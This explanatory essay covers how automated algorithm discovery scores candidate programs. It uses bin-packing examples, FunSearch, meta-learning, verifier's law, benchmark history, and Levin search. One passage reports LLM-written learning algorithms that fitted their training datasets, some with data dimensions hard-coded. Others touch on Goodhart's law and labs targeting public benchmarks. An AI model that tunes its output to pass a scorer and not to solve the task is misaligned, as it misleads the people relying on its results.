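# How candidate algorithms are scored, and why scoring matters for progress in AI

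## Candidates, evaluators and search: the basic ideas

An algorithm is a procedure for turning an input into an output, spelled out precisely enough for a machine to follow. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the method a navigation app uses to pick a route. People invented most of the algorithms now in use, but computers can also search for new ones. One program proposes an algorithm, another runs it and gives it a score, and the scores determine what the search tries next. This is usually called automated algorithm discovery. In the last few years it has produced new results in mathematics, computer engineering and the design of AI systems.

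Much other AI research also involves making very many attempts and sorting them by an automatic score. This is the basis for the argument that AI improves fastest where a computer can do the scoring unaided, and slowest where the results that matter take months to appear or differ from person to person. To judge that argument, we need to know what a score does and doesn't establish, and a very small packing problem can show most of this.

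### Two ways to pack four items

The bin packing problem is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins of a fixed capacity as possible. Cutting parts from sheets of material and assigning jobs to a cluster of computers are problems of this kind. In the online version, each item must go into a bin as soon as it arrives, before anyone knows what will come next.

Suppose each bin holds 10, and items of size 4, 5, 6 and 5 arrive in that order. The sizes add up to 20, so they need at least two bins. A standard rule called first fit puts each item into the first open bin with enough room, and opens a new bin if there is none. A second rule, which we'll call the gap rule, puts an item into an open bin only if the space left afterwards is 0 or at least 3. Otherwise it opens a new bin.

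| Item | First fit | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | opens bin 1 (6 left) | opens bin 1 (6 left) |
| 5 | bin 1 (1 left) | opens bin 2 (5 left) |
| 6 | opens bin 2 (4 left) | bin 1 (0 left) |
| 5 | opens bin 3 (5 left) | bin 2 (0 left) |
| Bins used | 3 | 2 |

The two rules first differ at the second item. First fit leaves a gap of 1 in bin 1, which no later item can fill. The gap rule leaves 6 units free in that bin, and the next item happens to be size 6.

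Each rule here is a candidate, meaning an algorithm or program that a search proposes for scoring. The evaluator is the procedure that runs or inspects a candidate and returns its score, which can be one number or several. For these rules, it would be a few lines of code that give the rule the four items, check that no bin holds more than 10, and count the bins. Papers also call the evaluator a verifier, a grader or a fitness function. First fit scores 3 and the gap rule scores 2, where lower is better.

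Now suppose that only two items arrive, 4 and then 5. First fit puts both into one bin. The gap rule opens a second bin to avoid leaving a gap of 1, but no more items arrive, so the extra bin is wasted. The ranking of the two rules has reversed. Which rule is better therefore depends on the items, and a score always describes an algorithm's performance on a particular set of test problems.

With several test problems the evaluator has to combine the results, usually by averaging. If $s(A, p_i)$ is the score of algorithm $A$ on test problem $p_i$, the overall score is

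$$S(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(A, p_i).$$

Even this step involves a choice that can change which rule wins. Over the two sequences, the rules tie at an average of two bins. If we instead measure the percentage of bins used above the fewest possible, first fit scores 50 and 0, and the gap rule scores 0 and 100. First fit then wins with the lower average, 25 against 50. *AlgoEvo* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of algorithm discovery as the best expected score over all problems of a given kind, within a budget. In practice an evaluator has only a sample of those problems, so the result depends on which problems the sample includes.

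### Searching for a better rule

Replacing the 3 in the gap rule with a number *b* gives a family of rules, each of which uses an open bin only if the item would leave a space of 0 or at least *b*. With whole-number sizes, *b* = 1 is first fit. A search might start there, score 3 on the four items, then try *b* = 2, score 2, and keep the change. Both *b* = 3 and *b* = 4 also score 2, so this test problem gives no reason to prefer any of the three. A second test problem, 4 followed by 4, favors *b* = 2 over *b* = 3, because *b* = 2 packs both items into one bin and *b* = 3 needs two.

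That is the whole cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting, and larger systems differ mostly in what they can propose. The program space is the set of all programs that a search could propose, given its language and its rules for changing programs. For the family above, it is a short list of whole numbers. For a search that may write any packing rule in the programming language Python, it is vast, and nearly all the programs in it are useless. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* that program space also has no clear notion of closeness. A small edit to the code can change its behaviour completely, so a series of small edits seldom raises the score steadily.

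Large language models (LLMs) have made such spaces easier to search. An LLM is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge quantity of adjustable numbers. It has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is computer code, so an LLM can write a plausible continuation of a half-written program. Using an LLM as the proposer therefore confines the search to a small region of program space where the programs at least look sensible.

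Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied this idea to bin packing with FunSearch, a system that shows an LLM two of the better programs so far and has it write another. The LLM writes only the function that gives each bin a priority for the arriving item, and a fixed skeleton handles the packing. The evaluator runs each new program on a set of inputs and discards it if it crashes, exceeds its time limit or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise, it combines the program's scores on those inputs into one. The search began from best fit, the rule that chooses the bin with the least room in which the item still fits.

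On a standard collection of packing problems, the resulting rule used between 2.47 and 5.30 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while best fit used 4.94 to 6.06 per cent more. Several of the rules FunSearch found put an item into a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more space left. This strategy is roughly a more complicated form of the gap rule.

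*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why the strategy succeeds. Item sizes in these problems run from 20 to 100 and each bin holds 150, so no item fits in a gap under 20. Avoiding such gaps helps only if enough items follow to use the space left open. The evolved rule beat best fit by about 2 per cent on average on sequences of 500 items, but did worse than best fit on sequences of fewer than about 90. The reversal between 4, 5, 6, 5 and 4, 5 is a small example of the same effect. Herrmann and Pallez then reduced the strategy to two numbers, the largest gap that counts as tight and the smallest that counts as roomy. The gap rule is essentially the case of 0 and 3. With 5 and 24, their version slightly outperformed the evolved rule. They could tune it on a laptop in minutes, whereas FunSearch had drawn on the order of a million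 samples from its LLM.

The type of problem matters as much as its length. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five LLM-written packing rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. One FunSearch rule had evolved on item sizes from one statistical distribution. On problems of that kind with 5,000 items, it used 0.69 per cent more bins than the minimum, against 4.14 per cent for best fit. It came last on all 12 datasets, with an overall excess almost 20 times that of best fit. Both results are correct, but anyone who saw only the first would have badly misjudged the rule.

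Often an evaluator can't measure what people want. A haulage firm wants a low bill for next year's shipments, which nobody can measure today, so it would probably test a packing rule on last year's. The number of bins the rule uses for those shipments is then a proxy, a score used in place of a goal that is too slow, costly or vague to measure.

Researchers sometimes also use a stand-in because the real quantity is too coarse to guide a search. Suppose one packing of the four items fills three bins to 9, 6 and 5, and another fills them to 10, 5 and 5. Both use three bins, but the second is one move away from using two. A measure named after the researcher Emanuel Falkenauer raises the fraction of each bin that is full to a power and averages the results. With squares, the first packing scores about 0.47 and the second 0.50. Sim and colleagues used this measure to guide their search for item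 sequences on which one chosen rule beats the other nine, but they stopped each search only when the chosen rule won on the actual bin count.

### Algorithms that produce algorithms

"Put the 4 with the 6, and the two 5s together" is a solution. It packs these four items perfectly but can't be reused for the next delivery. The gap rule is an algorithm that produces a solution for any delivery. The search that tried different values of *b* is a meta-algorithm, an algorithm whose output is another algorithm, in this case a packing rule. FunSearch is also a meta-algorithm.

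Scoring takes much more work at each successive level. Checking a solution takes a moment, but scoring an algorithm means running it on every test problem. Scoring a meta-algorithm even once means running an entire search and then scoring the algorithm it produces. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 to 1,400 dollars for a single FunSearch experiment.

In machine learning, a meta-algorithm usually outputs a learning algorithm. A learning algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a model, such as a program that names the object in a photograph, until the model's errors on a set of examples are small. People normally design learning algorithms by hand. One component is the loss function, a formula for how wrong an answer is. A search can look for a better loss function just as it can look for a better packing rule.

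Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, use this case to define some terms. The inner loop is one run of a candidate learning algorithm, which trains one model on one problem. Here, that means training an image classifier with the candidate loss function on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then measuring its accuracy on ImageNet pictures held back from training. The meta-loop is the outer process that changes the candidate algorithm based on inner-loop scores. It might revise the loss function many times, training new classifiers each time on ImageNet and on a smaller collection, CIFAR-10. These two collections are the meta-train problems, which are used to develop the algorithm. The researchers then judge the finished loss function by training another classifier with it on CIFAR-100, the meta-test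 problem, which played no part in the search.

Evaluators therefore need to hold back both individual examples and whole datasets. Testing a classifier on unseen ImageNet pictures shows whether it has learned more than its training examples, but only a test on an unseen dataset can show whether the loss function works beyond the datasets that shaped it. Goldie and colleagues complain that existing tests of algorithm discovery generally omit unseen datasets. In their own experiments, LLMs wrote components of this kind. The standard human-designed versions did better relative to the LLMs' versions on meta-test datasets than on meta-train ones, a sign that the LLMs' algorithms had partly adapted to the meta-train data. Some of these algorithms even had the dimensions of that data hard-coded.

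The meta-loop can change something much smaller than a formula. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the learning rate, a single number that sets how far each adjustment goes, among the usual choices. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges that under such a broad definition, even trying settings at random and keeping the best would count as learning to learn.

The same two levels appear in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions in an environment, such as a game, and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts itself so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A packing rule could be a policy, with a small penalty for each bin it opens. Meta-reinforcement learning instead learns the algorithm that outputs the policy, as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*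 (2023) explains.

### Proofs, measurements and opinions

Some evaluators give an exact answer. A cap set is a collection of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three sum to zero when the arithmetic wraps around at 3. FunSearch found one with 512 members in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A computer can prove that it is a cap set by checking all of its roughly 22 million triples. An algebraic identity is just as easy to verify by expanding both sides.

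A proof can cover infinitely many cases. Mathematicians have proved that first fit never uses more than 1.7 times the fewest possible bins, for any items in any order, which testing on sample sequences could not establish. Testing and proof can also be used in succession. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a geometric construction produced by AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. A second AI system derived a proof that the construction works in general, and a third put the proof into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify.

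A proof checker gives a search little guidance. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) contrasts programs, which receive a number that the search tries to raise, with proofs, which a verifier either accepts or rejects. A rejected proof may be one line short or complete nonsense, and the verdict is the same. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because their method needs a score that reflects partial improvement.

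Measured performance does reflect it. Error rates, running times and average bin counts are all measurements. Goldie and colleagues let a search target accuracy, or the electricity or time needed to reach a given level of performance. But a measurement holds only for the problems and conditions of the test, as the packing results show.

Only human judgement is available for some qualities. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, but Herrmann and Pallez, specialists in scheduling, read the same packing rules and disagreed. They discovered only by experiment that one rule behaved as if it had a cut-off at a gap of about 20, a number they could not find in the code. The two groups disagree about what "interpretable" should mean, not about how many bins the rule uses. Herrmann and Pallez set a demanding standard, under which a reader should have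 been able to predict from the code that the rule would beat best fit. Leleu and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a discovery is original also takes expertise. Much of what people want from a conversation needs human judgement too, and the most common substitute for a measurement there is a vote between two answers.

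## The argument that measurable tasks progress fastest

Several AI researchers think that the difference between tasks a computer can score and tasks that need human judgement largely determines which abilities of AI systems improve quickly. Their argument has four premises:

1. A score makes candidates comparable.
2. Comparison allows selection.
3. Many cheap trials, with selection, bring improvement.
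4. A better score means a better algorithm.

If the first three premises hold, scores should rise fastest on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check attempted solutions automatically and reliably. The fourth is needed to conclude that a rising score means progress people would care about. It can fail, for example, through Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. The argument therefore applies only where a better score means a better algorithm, and a rising score alone can't show that it does.

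### What selection can do

Suppose a search generates packing rules at random, and their quality follows a bell curve. The best of 10 rules will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the typical one (a standard deviation measures how widely the rules vary in quality). The best of 1,000 will be about 3.2 better, and the best of a million about 4.9, only about three times the gain from 10.

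Selection achieves much more when each round builds on the last. Suppose a search makes ten attempts, keeps the best, makes ten variations on it, and continues for ten rounds. If each batch of variations spreads as widely around its starting point as the first batch did, the total gain is about 15 standard deviations. The same 100 attempts in a single batch gain only about 2.5. No real search gains this much, because a good algorithm is harder to improve than a bad one, but the calculation helps explain why FunSearch builds on its better programs instead of generating a million unrelated ones.

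This argument assumes that a slightly better attempt gets a higher score than a poor one. Suppose a lock has six dials of ten digits each, which makes a million combinations. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, finding the combination takes about half a million tries on average. If a display also shows how many dials are correct, someone can turn one dial at a time and finish within 60 tries, even though checking a combination is equally easy in both cases.

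Many evaluators work like the lock without a display. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Running many trials brings improvement only if the score gives partial credit or the proposer is already good enough to succeed occasionally. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average, a thousand attempts will produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time, and the search can build on it. If the rate is one in a trillion, even a million attempts will almost certainly all fail. Without partial credit, those failures all get the same score, so the search has no basis for ranking the candidates.

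### The common task framework

Researchers ran a version of this process with people long before LLMs could write code. The statistician David Donoho (2023) recalls in *Data Science at the Singularity* that data analysis contests existed by the early 1980s, but that an entrant could do well just by showing an interesting view of the data.

From 1987, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised most of its speech and language research around well-defined tasks with numerical scoring, according to the linguist Mark Liberman in *Reproducible Science at AAAS 2011* (2011). Liberman calls this the common task framework. All the teams work from the same data, their systems are scored by a fixed metric, and the organisers hold back some data to test the finished systems.

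DARPA adopted the framework out of distrust. Liberman says it began as a guard against fraud, and Narayanan (2024), in *Pre-read*, traces it to a credibility crisis in language technology. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, give a similar origin for benchmarks, which pair a shared dataset with a metric. After the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in funding and confidence, government funders wanted a more accurate idea of what their grants were buying. A funder who can't judge a polished demonstration can still use an error rate to judge a system, provided the builders haven't tuned it to the test data.

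The framework helped catch bad work, but in Liberman's account its most important effects may have been to lower the barriers to entry and speed up communication between researchers. Koch and colleagues explain that once a rich institution has paid for a dataset, anyone can compete on it. Researchers can tell from a single number whether a new method is an improvement, without waiting for peer review.

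Benchmark scores have proved surprisingly good for comparing systems. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt points out that image classifiers rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. The ranking is enough for selecting the better system, even though the accuracy figures themselves don't carry over from one dataset to another.

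LLMs have made rankings less dependable. Each model trains on a huge amount of web text that outsiders can't inspect, so a weaker model may win because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training for the task before testing it. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can also change the order of the top ones.

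Progress also requires that researchers can build on the winning algorithm. Donoho argues that a field advances at the speed of recent AI only when it has shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun exactly, and challenges with a defined task and metric. He calls this combination frictionless reproducibility because repeating someone else's experiment takes almost no effort.

His examples show what happens when one of the three is missing. The million-dollar Netflix challenge of 2009 had shared data and a score, but competitors didn't generally share their code, so others couldn't build on their methods. Many clinical researchers can't share patient records, so other groups have no common dataset to test on. Scientists who share data and code without a challenge can repeat each other's work but have no agreed score to improve.

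An automated search like FunSearch meets all three conditions within one computer system. It tests every candidate on the same problems, can copy and edit any earlier program, and ranks all the programs by one score. Donoho describes a cycle among research groups in which each advance on the leaderboard prompts others to copy and modify it. FunSearch can therefore run this cycle without anyone writing a paper.

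An automated search is also stricter than scientists are about what it selects. Scientists choose methods for many reasons, and a leaderboard influences only some of their choices. Donoho describes how Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, went from a curiosity to a near-requirement over a few project meetings. He looked at several rivals and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to reuse and made attractive plots.

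### Verifier's law

Some tasks, such as sudoku, take a long time to solve but very little time to check. Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that this asymmetry has become central to AI because reinforcement learning now works on a wide range of tasks. Anything that can check a solution can also supply the reward for training. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

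Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties, which the table applies to three tasks. The diet is his own example of an idea that is much easier to propose than to check.

| Property | Packing rule, on fixed test problems | Factors of a large number | A new diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Yes | No, it takes years |
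| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many more volunteers |
| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked by how good they are | Yes | No | Yes, with a large enough trial |

These properties determine how much a system can learn in a given time. If one check takes a second, a thousand computers can score more than 86 million attempts in a day. Training can then make a great many adjustments to a neural network, each based on useful information. Wei thinks this speed of iteration is why progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

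Most benchmarks lack the fifth property, a continuous score, because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei argues that averaging over many questions restores one. This works for questions of mixed difficulty, where a slightly better model gets slightly more of them right, but it doesn't help with a single hard problem on which every attempt fails.

People can also make a task easier to verify. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of test cases does the same for many programs. Donoho describes a more elaborate case from medical statistics, finding subgroups in drug trial data. Nobody knows the right answer in real data, so Stephen Ruberg and his co-authors generated artificial data with known subgroups, which let them score more than 100 competitors exactly. They still had to make the artificial data realistic enough for success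 on it to indicate success on real data.

Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*, with a shorter list of conditions. An AI can practise a task if the environment is resettable (the AI can start again after each attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can reward the attempts). The first condition adds to Wei's list, which is mostly about judging solutions. For example, a negotiator who offends a client can't rerun the meeting, even if the outcome was clear.

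Karpathy compares this with the arrival of ordinary computing. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer could take over a job was whether someone could write out its rules, as with bookkeeping. Now, he argues, the best predictor is whether a machine can check the result. AI can still improve at tasks that a machine can't check, but progress depends on imitating people or on skills that carry over from other training. He expects a "jagged" frontier, with AI systems beyond top experts at some verifiable tasks and well behind at tasks that need strategy or common sense. His examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and maximising the time people spend watching videos, which is easy to measure whether or not the viewers are better off.

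Neither Wei nor Karpathy gives a scale for verifiability, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. The claim would be easier to test if someone first graded many tasks on the five properties and then compared their rates of progress.

### Easy to check, hard to solve

Factoring, the task of finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a known number, is a counterexample. An answer is easy to check by multiplying the primes, but the security of much of today's encryption depends on nobody being able to factor very large numbers. Alperen Keles uses this example to correct his earlier claim that verifiability sets the limit of what LLMs can do.

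Keles argues that a wrong answer contains no information about how wrong it is. For example, the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. The guess 61 × 132 gives 8,052, which misses by only 1, but 61 and 132 are far from the true factors. A score based on the size of the miss would be continuous but wouldn't guide a search toward them. In chess or programming, by contrast, comparing two attempts usually gives some indication of what to do differently. Keles therefore amends his claim to say that the limit is "verifiable progress".

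There are two possible ways to defend verifier's law against this objection. Wei limits the law to tasks that are possible to solve, and fast factoring may not be. But nobody has proved that it is impossible, and using this exception for every unsolved task would make the law very hard to refute. The better defence is the fifth property, continuous reward, if we take it to require a score that guides the search towards better solutions. On that reading, Keles and Wei largely agree.

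The objection also applies to guessing factors, but much less to inventing factoring algorithms. An algorithm that factors 60-digit numbers in half the usual time is measurably better, even if it can't factor a 600-digit number. People have made a lot of progress this way. Modern methods are enormously faster than trying divisors one by one, so Keles goes too far in writing that nobody has found anything essentially better than brute force. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) reports that the largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. The computing time used in record attempts also grew about ten-thousandfold after 1990, so it is unclear how much of the growth in digits came from better algorithms.

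### Where progress is visible

Measurable fields may only seem to progress fastest, because their progress is easier to see. Wei's main evidence is open to this objection. He observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include almost no hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

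Grace studied six domains: logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She chose areas where improvement is easy to measure, and warned that such measures tend to overstate the progress people care about. For instance, it is easier to measure how well a program recognises speech under particular conditions than the range of conditions in which it works.

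Grace reports that programs for SAT problems improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year in regular competitions, while surveys that chose their test problems after the fact showed much faster progress on the same kind of task. Because of this distortion, she recommends trusting competitions over retrospective studies.

Grace's domains also show that measured tasks can progress at very different rates. Some methods for planning and scheduling problems roughly doubled in speed every year. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, where a 50-point lead means an expected score of about 57 per cent. Several kinds of machine learning had good benchmarks but were making smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. One speech researcher whom Grace cites thought that transcription of conversation was levelling off at an error rate of 20 to 50 per cent. Machine learning has since advanced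 far beyond that, so a plateau on a measured task may last only until somebody has a new idea.

These rates are also hard to compare because they have no common unit. Each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine but adds a fixed amount to its Elo rating, so the same progress can look explosive when measured in positions and steady when measured in Elo. Grace makes a similar point about translation, where a gain of one percentage point probably matters more to users at 90 per cent accuracy than at 30. The claim that measurable tasks progress fastest is clear when it compares the same task with and without a usable score, but much less clear when it compares different tasks, such as chess and teaching.

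If measurability only made progress visible, slow and careful human judgement should find equally fast progress on tasks without automatic scores. One group of researchers tested this in 2026 by paying experts to grade such tasks.

### Compute, data and money

Fields with good metrics often have other advantages. Grace concluded that better algorithms had contributed between 50 and 100 per cent as much as better hardware in the domains she studied, so at least half of the progress came from faster computers. A field where faster computers don't help would have gone without that share of the progress, even with a perfect metric.

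The ImageNet competition of 2012, which started the boom in deep learning, shows how hard it is to separate the causes of progress. Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of about 15 per cent, while everyone else had about 25 per cent. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of network they used, told a correspondent whom Grace quotes that the method was old. He credited a very efficient implementation on graphics chips, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. The team could use scores to choose which tricks to keep, but this process would have been much slower without the chips and impossible without the data.

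Protein structure prediction has a longer record. Researchers have competed to predict the shapes of proteins since 1994 in a regular contest called CASP, which Donoho credits with following all three of his conditions rigorously. Progress was gradual for many years. Then the AI company DeepMind entered with what Donoho calls "overwhelming computational resources", and performance jumped. Entries had already been scored for more than two decades, so scoring can't have been sufficient for rapid progress. But it gave DeepMind a clear target and let everyone else see at once that the new method was better.

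Donoho thinks deep learning outperformed other machine-learning methods because of money. Technology companies hired thousands of people to work on it and spent billions of dollars on computing. He suspects that other methods would have improved similarly with the same investment and the same culture of shared data, code and challenges.

Karpathy also argues that verifiability makes rapid progress possible, but that whether it happens depends on which verifiable tasks AI companies choose to train on. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports a later talk in which Karpathy used chess as an example. OpenAI's GPT-4 played much better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, even though chess had not become easier to check. Karpathy attributed the improvement to what OpenAI put into the training data.

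Investment and measurability influence each other, though. The funders of the 1980s demanded scores to help them decide where to put their money, and a company will more readily pay for a million training attempts if it can tell which ones succeeded. Researchers also gravitate toward existing scores. Koch and colleagues examined dataset use in machine-learning papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that research was concentrating on fewer datasets. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a research community uses all its datasets equally and 1 if it uses only one. By 2020 the median was 0.60. Researchers at a handful of elite institutions had created most of the dominant datasets, so which tasks have good scores depends partly on who could afford to build them.

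Compute and money are therefore rival explanations for progress, but also part of how a score affects it. Separating their effect from the score's would take two fields with similar funding and computing power but very different evaluators, and none of the historical cases above comes close to that.

### Scores without explanations

A field can also improve its scores without learning much. In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, David Chapman complains that papers commonly report the percentage one type of system got right on one type of task, without offering a hypothesis to explain it. To find the explanation, researchers would have to run many variants of the program on many variants of the task and compare entirely different designs. Competition on benchmarks rewards tinkering instead. He gives the example of a company whose advertising clicks rise by 0.73 per cent, a gain that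 could vanish tomorrow if nobody knows the reason for it.

None of the first three premises requires understanding why an algorithm works, but not understanding it becomes a problem when conditions change. For instance, Herrmann and Pallez's explanation of FunSearch's packing rule also explains why the rule does poorly on short sequences. With this kind of explanation, people can tell where a better score still means a better algorithm.

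But Chapman's own history shows that explanations without scores can go badly wrong. The dominant AI research of the 1950s to 1980s tried to reproduce reasoning with explicit symbols and rules, and produced exciting accounts of how minds work. As Chapman tells it, a typical experiment ran the program on three small inputs and found that it gave the desired outputs. When researchers later tested the theories hard, nearly all of them turned out to be false, and the research programme collapsed around 1990. DARPA had begun its scored language tasks only three years earlier. A metric and held-back data provide the kind of test those theories had lacked, though not a theory.

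### Mathematics, faster code and open questions

Mathematics provides some of the clearest recent support for the argument. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. The research institute Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best score then was about 5 per cent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Astra then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

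These two scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026, Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The errors can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were unanswerable, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would equal less than 9 per cent on the sound problems. The errors do show that "objective truth" depends on a correct answer key.

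AI companies also directed their effort at tasks with public scores. *State of play of AI progress* (2025), by Nathan Lambert, described popular benchmarks as training goals for these companies. Lambert wrote that they avoid training on the test questions themselves but pay up to millions of dollars for new material that looks practically identical. He named FrontierMath as one of the benchmarks that leading laboratories would keep targeting. This fits the argument well, since companies ran the trials that raised the score because the score was public. For the same reason, the rise on Tier 4 is weak evidence about skills that no one has targeted.

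Progress in making code faster has followed a similar pattern. Anthropic tests each of its new Claude models by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*, drawing on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, gives an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

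Anthropic designed the test, ran it on its own models and reported the results. The result also depends on how much room for improvement the starting program had, so a 52-fold speed-up on this task doesn't mean that AI research goes 52 times faster. Anthropic had already decided what to improve, how to measure it and what counted as correct, which left Claude a task with all five of Wei's properties. Audience Intelligence describes the task as involving original research, but Anthropic's decisions were a large part of that research.

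Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when those decisions are left open. They took two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave AI agents the central question of each. An agent is an LLM that carries out a long series of actions by itself, such as writing and running code. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Kirgis and colleagues had the papers' original authors grade the results because ordinary peer review is overloaded and erratic, and existing automatic tests cover only narrow tasks.

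The agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using a different company's model, had a similar result. Expert grading of this kind is needed to address the visibility objection. In this case, the grading showed a real gap in ability, not just a lack of measurements, at least on these two questions.

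Two papers are a small sample, and a single test in 2026 can't show how fast agents are improving at open questions. The original authors may also have preferred answers that resembled their own. The test also doesn't prove that the missing score caused the failure, because choosing a promising experiment may be harder than writing the code for it. Someone could separate these explanations by giving one group of agents an expert's grade after every attempt and comparing it with a group that gets none. In this test, the agents could check whether their code ran as often as they liked, but they had no such check on whether an experiment was worth running. The people best placed to judge that graded only what the agents produced.

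## Searching a space of programs with an automatic evaluator

Even with a perfect evaluator, a search needs a way to choose which programs to try. The simplest is to try them all in order. A computer stores a program as a string of bits, and there are $2^L$ bit strings of length $L$, so each extra bit doubles the number to test. There are about a million strings of 20 bits and about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, which is roughly the length of 12 characters of text. A computer testing a billion strings per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through the 100-bit strings. Even the gap rule takes far more than 12 characters to write in Python.

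Some programs also run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. A search that waits for each program to finish before starting the next will eventually get stuck.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that avoids getting stuck on programs that never halt. It works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check. In phase $k$, the search runs every program of length $l \le k$ for $2^{k-l}$ steps, so shorter programs get more time, and each program's time doubles in the next phase. The search stops when a program produces a solution that passes the check.

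We can work out what this costs. Levin's method uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the sum of $2^{-l}$ over all programs is at most 1. Phase $k$ then takes at most $2^k$ steps in total. Suppose that a program of length $l$ can find and check a solution in $t$ steps. It gets enough time in the first phase where $2^{k-l}$ is at least $t$. Adding up all the phases so far gives

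$$T < 4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t,$$

if we ignore the cost of switching between programs.

The factor $4 \cdot 2^l$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so universal search is slower than the best possible program by at most a constant factor, even if no one knows what that program is. But the constant is about 4 million for a 20-bit program and $5 \times 10^{30}$ for a 100-bit one, so universal search can't find long programs in practice, even though it can handle programs that never stop.

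### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Levin's method favours short programs. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no other preference would work better on every problem. Their result, one of the "no free lunch" theorems, is that for a finite set of candidates, any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well on average over all possible ways of assigning scores to the candidates.

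Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible assignments of scores. If we test A and it scores 1, four assignments remain. B scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and so does C. A's score therefore doesn't help us choose which candidate to test next.

A search can therefore beat random guessing only if its preferences suit the problems it is used on. A programmer can build in a preference for short programs, or for small changes to good programs, and on some problems this will be enough. The theorems don't imply that a search needs a preference learned from data.

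The theorems also don't imply that all methods are equally good in practice, because they average over problems that are mostly unlike the ones people pose. A table marking every 100-bit program as a pass or a fail has about $10^{30}$ entries. Nearly all such tables have no pattern, so an evaluator for one of them would have to store the whole table. Any evaluator that people can write follows a much shorter rule, which often leaves regularities that a search can use.

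The probabilities an LLM gives to programs can be compared directly with Levin search's preference for short ones. If an LLM writes a program with probability $q$, getting that program takes $1/q$ independent samples on average. A program with a probability of one in a million therefore takes about as many attempts as there are 20-bit strings, even if it is thousands of bits long. The weakness is that an LLM may give a very unusual algorithm a far lower probability than that.

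### From random mutations to edits by an LLM

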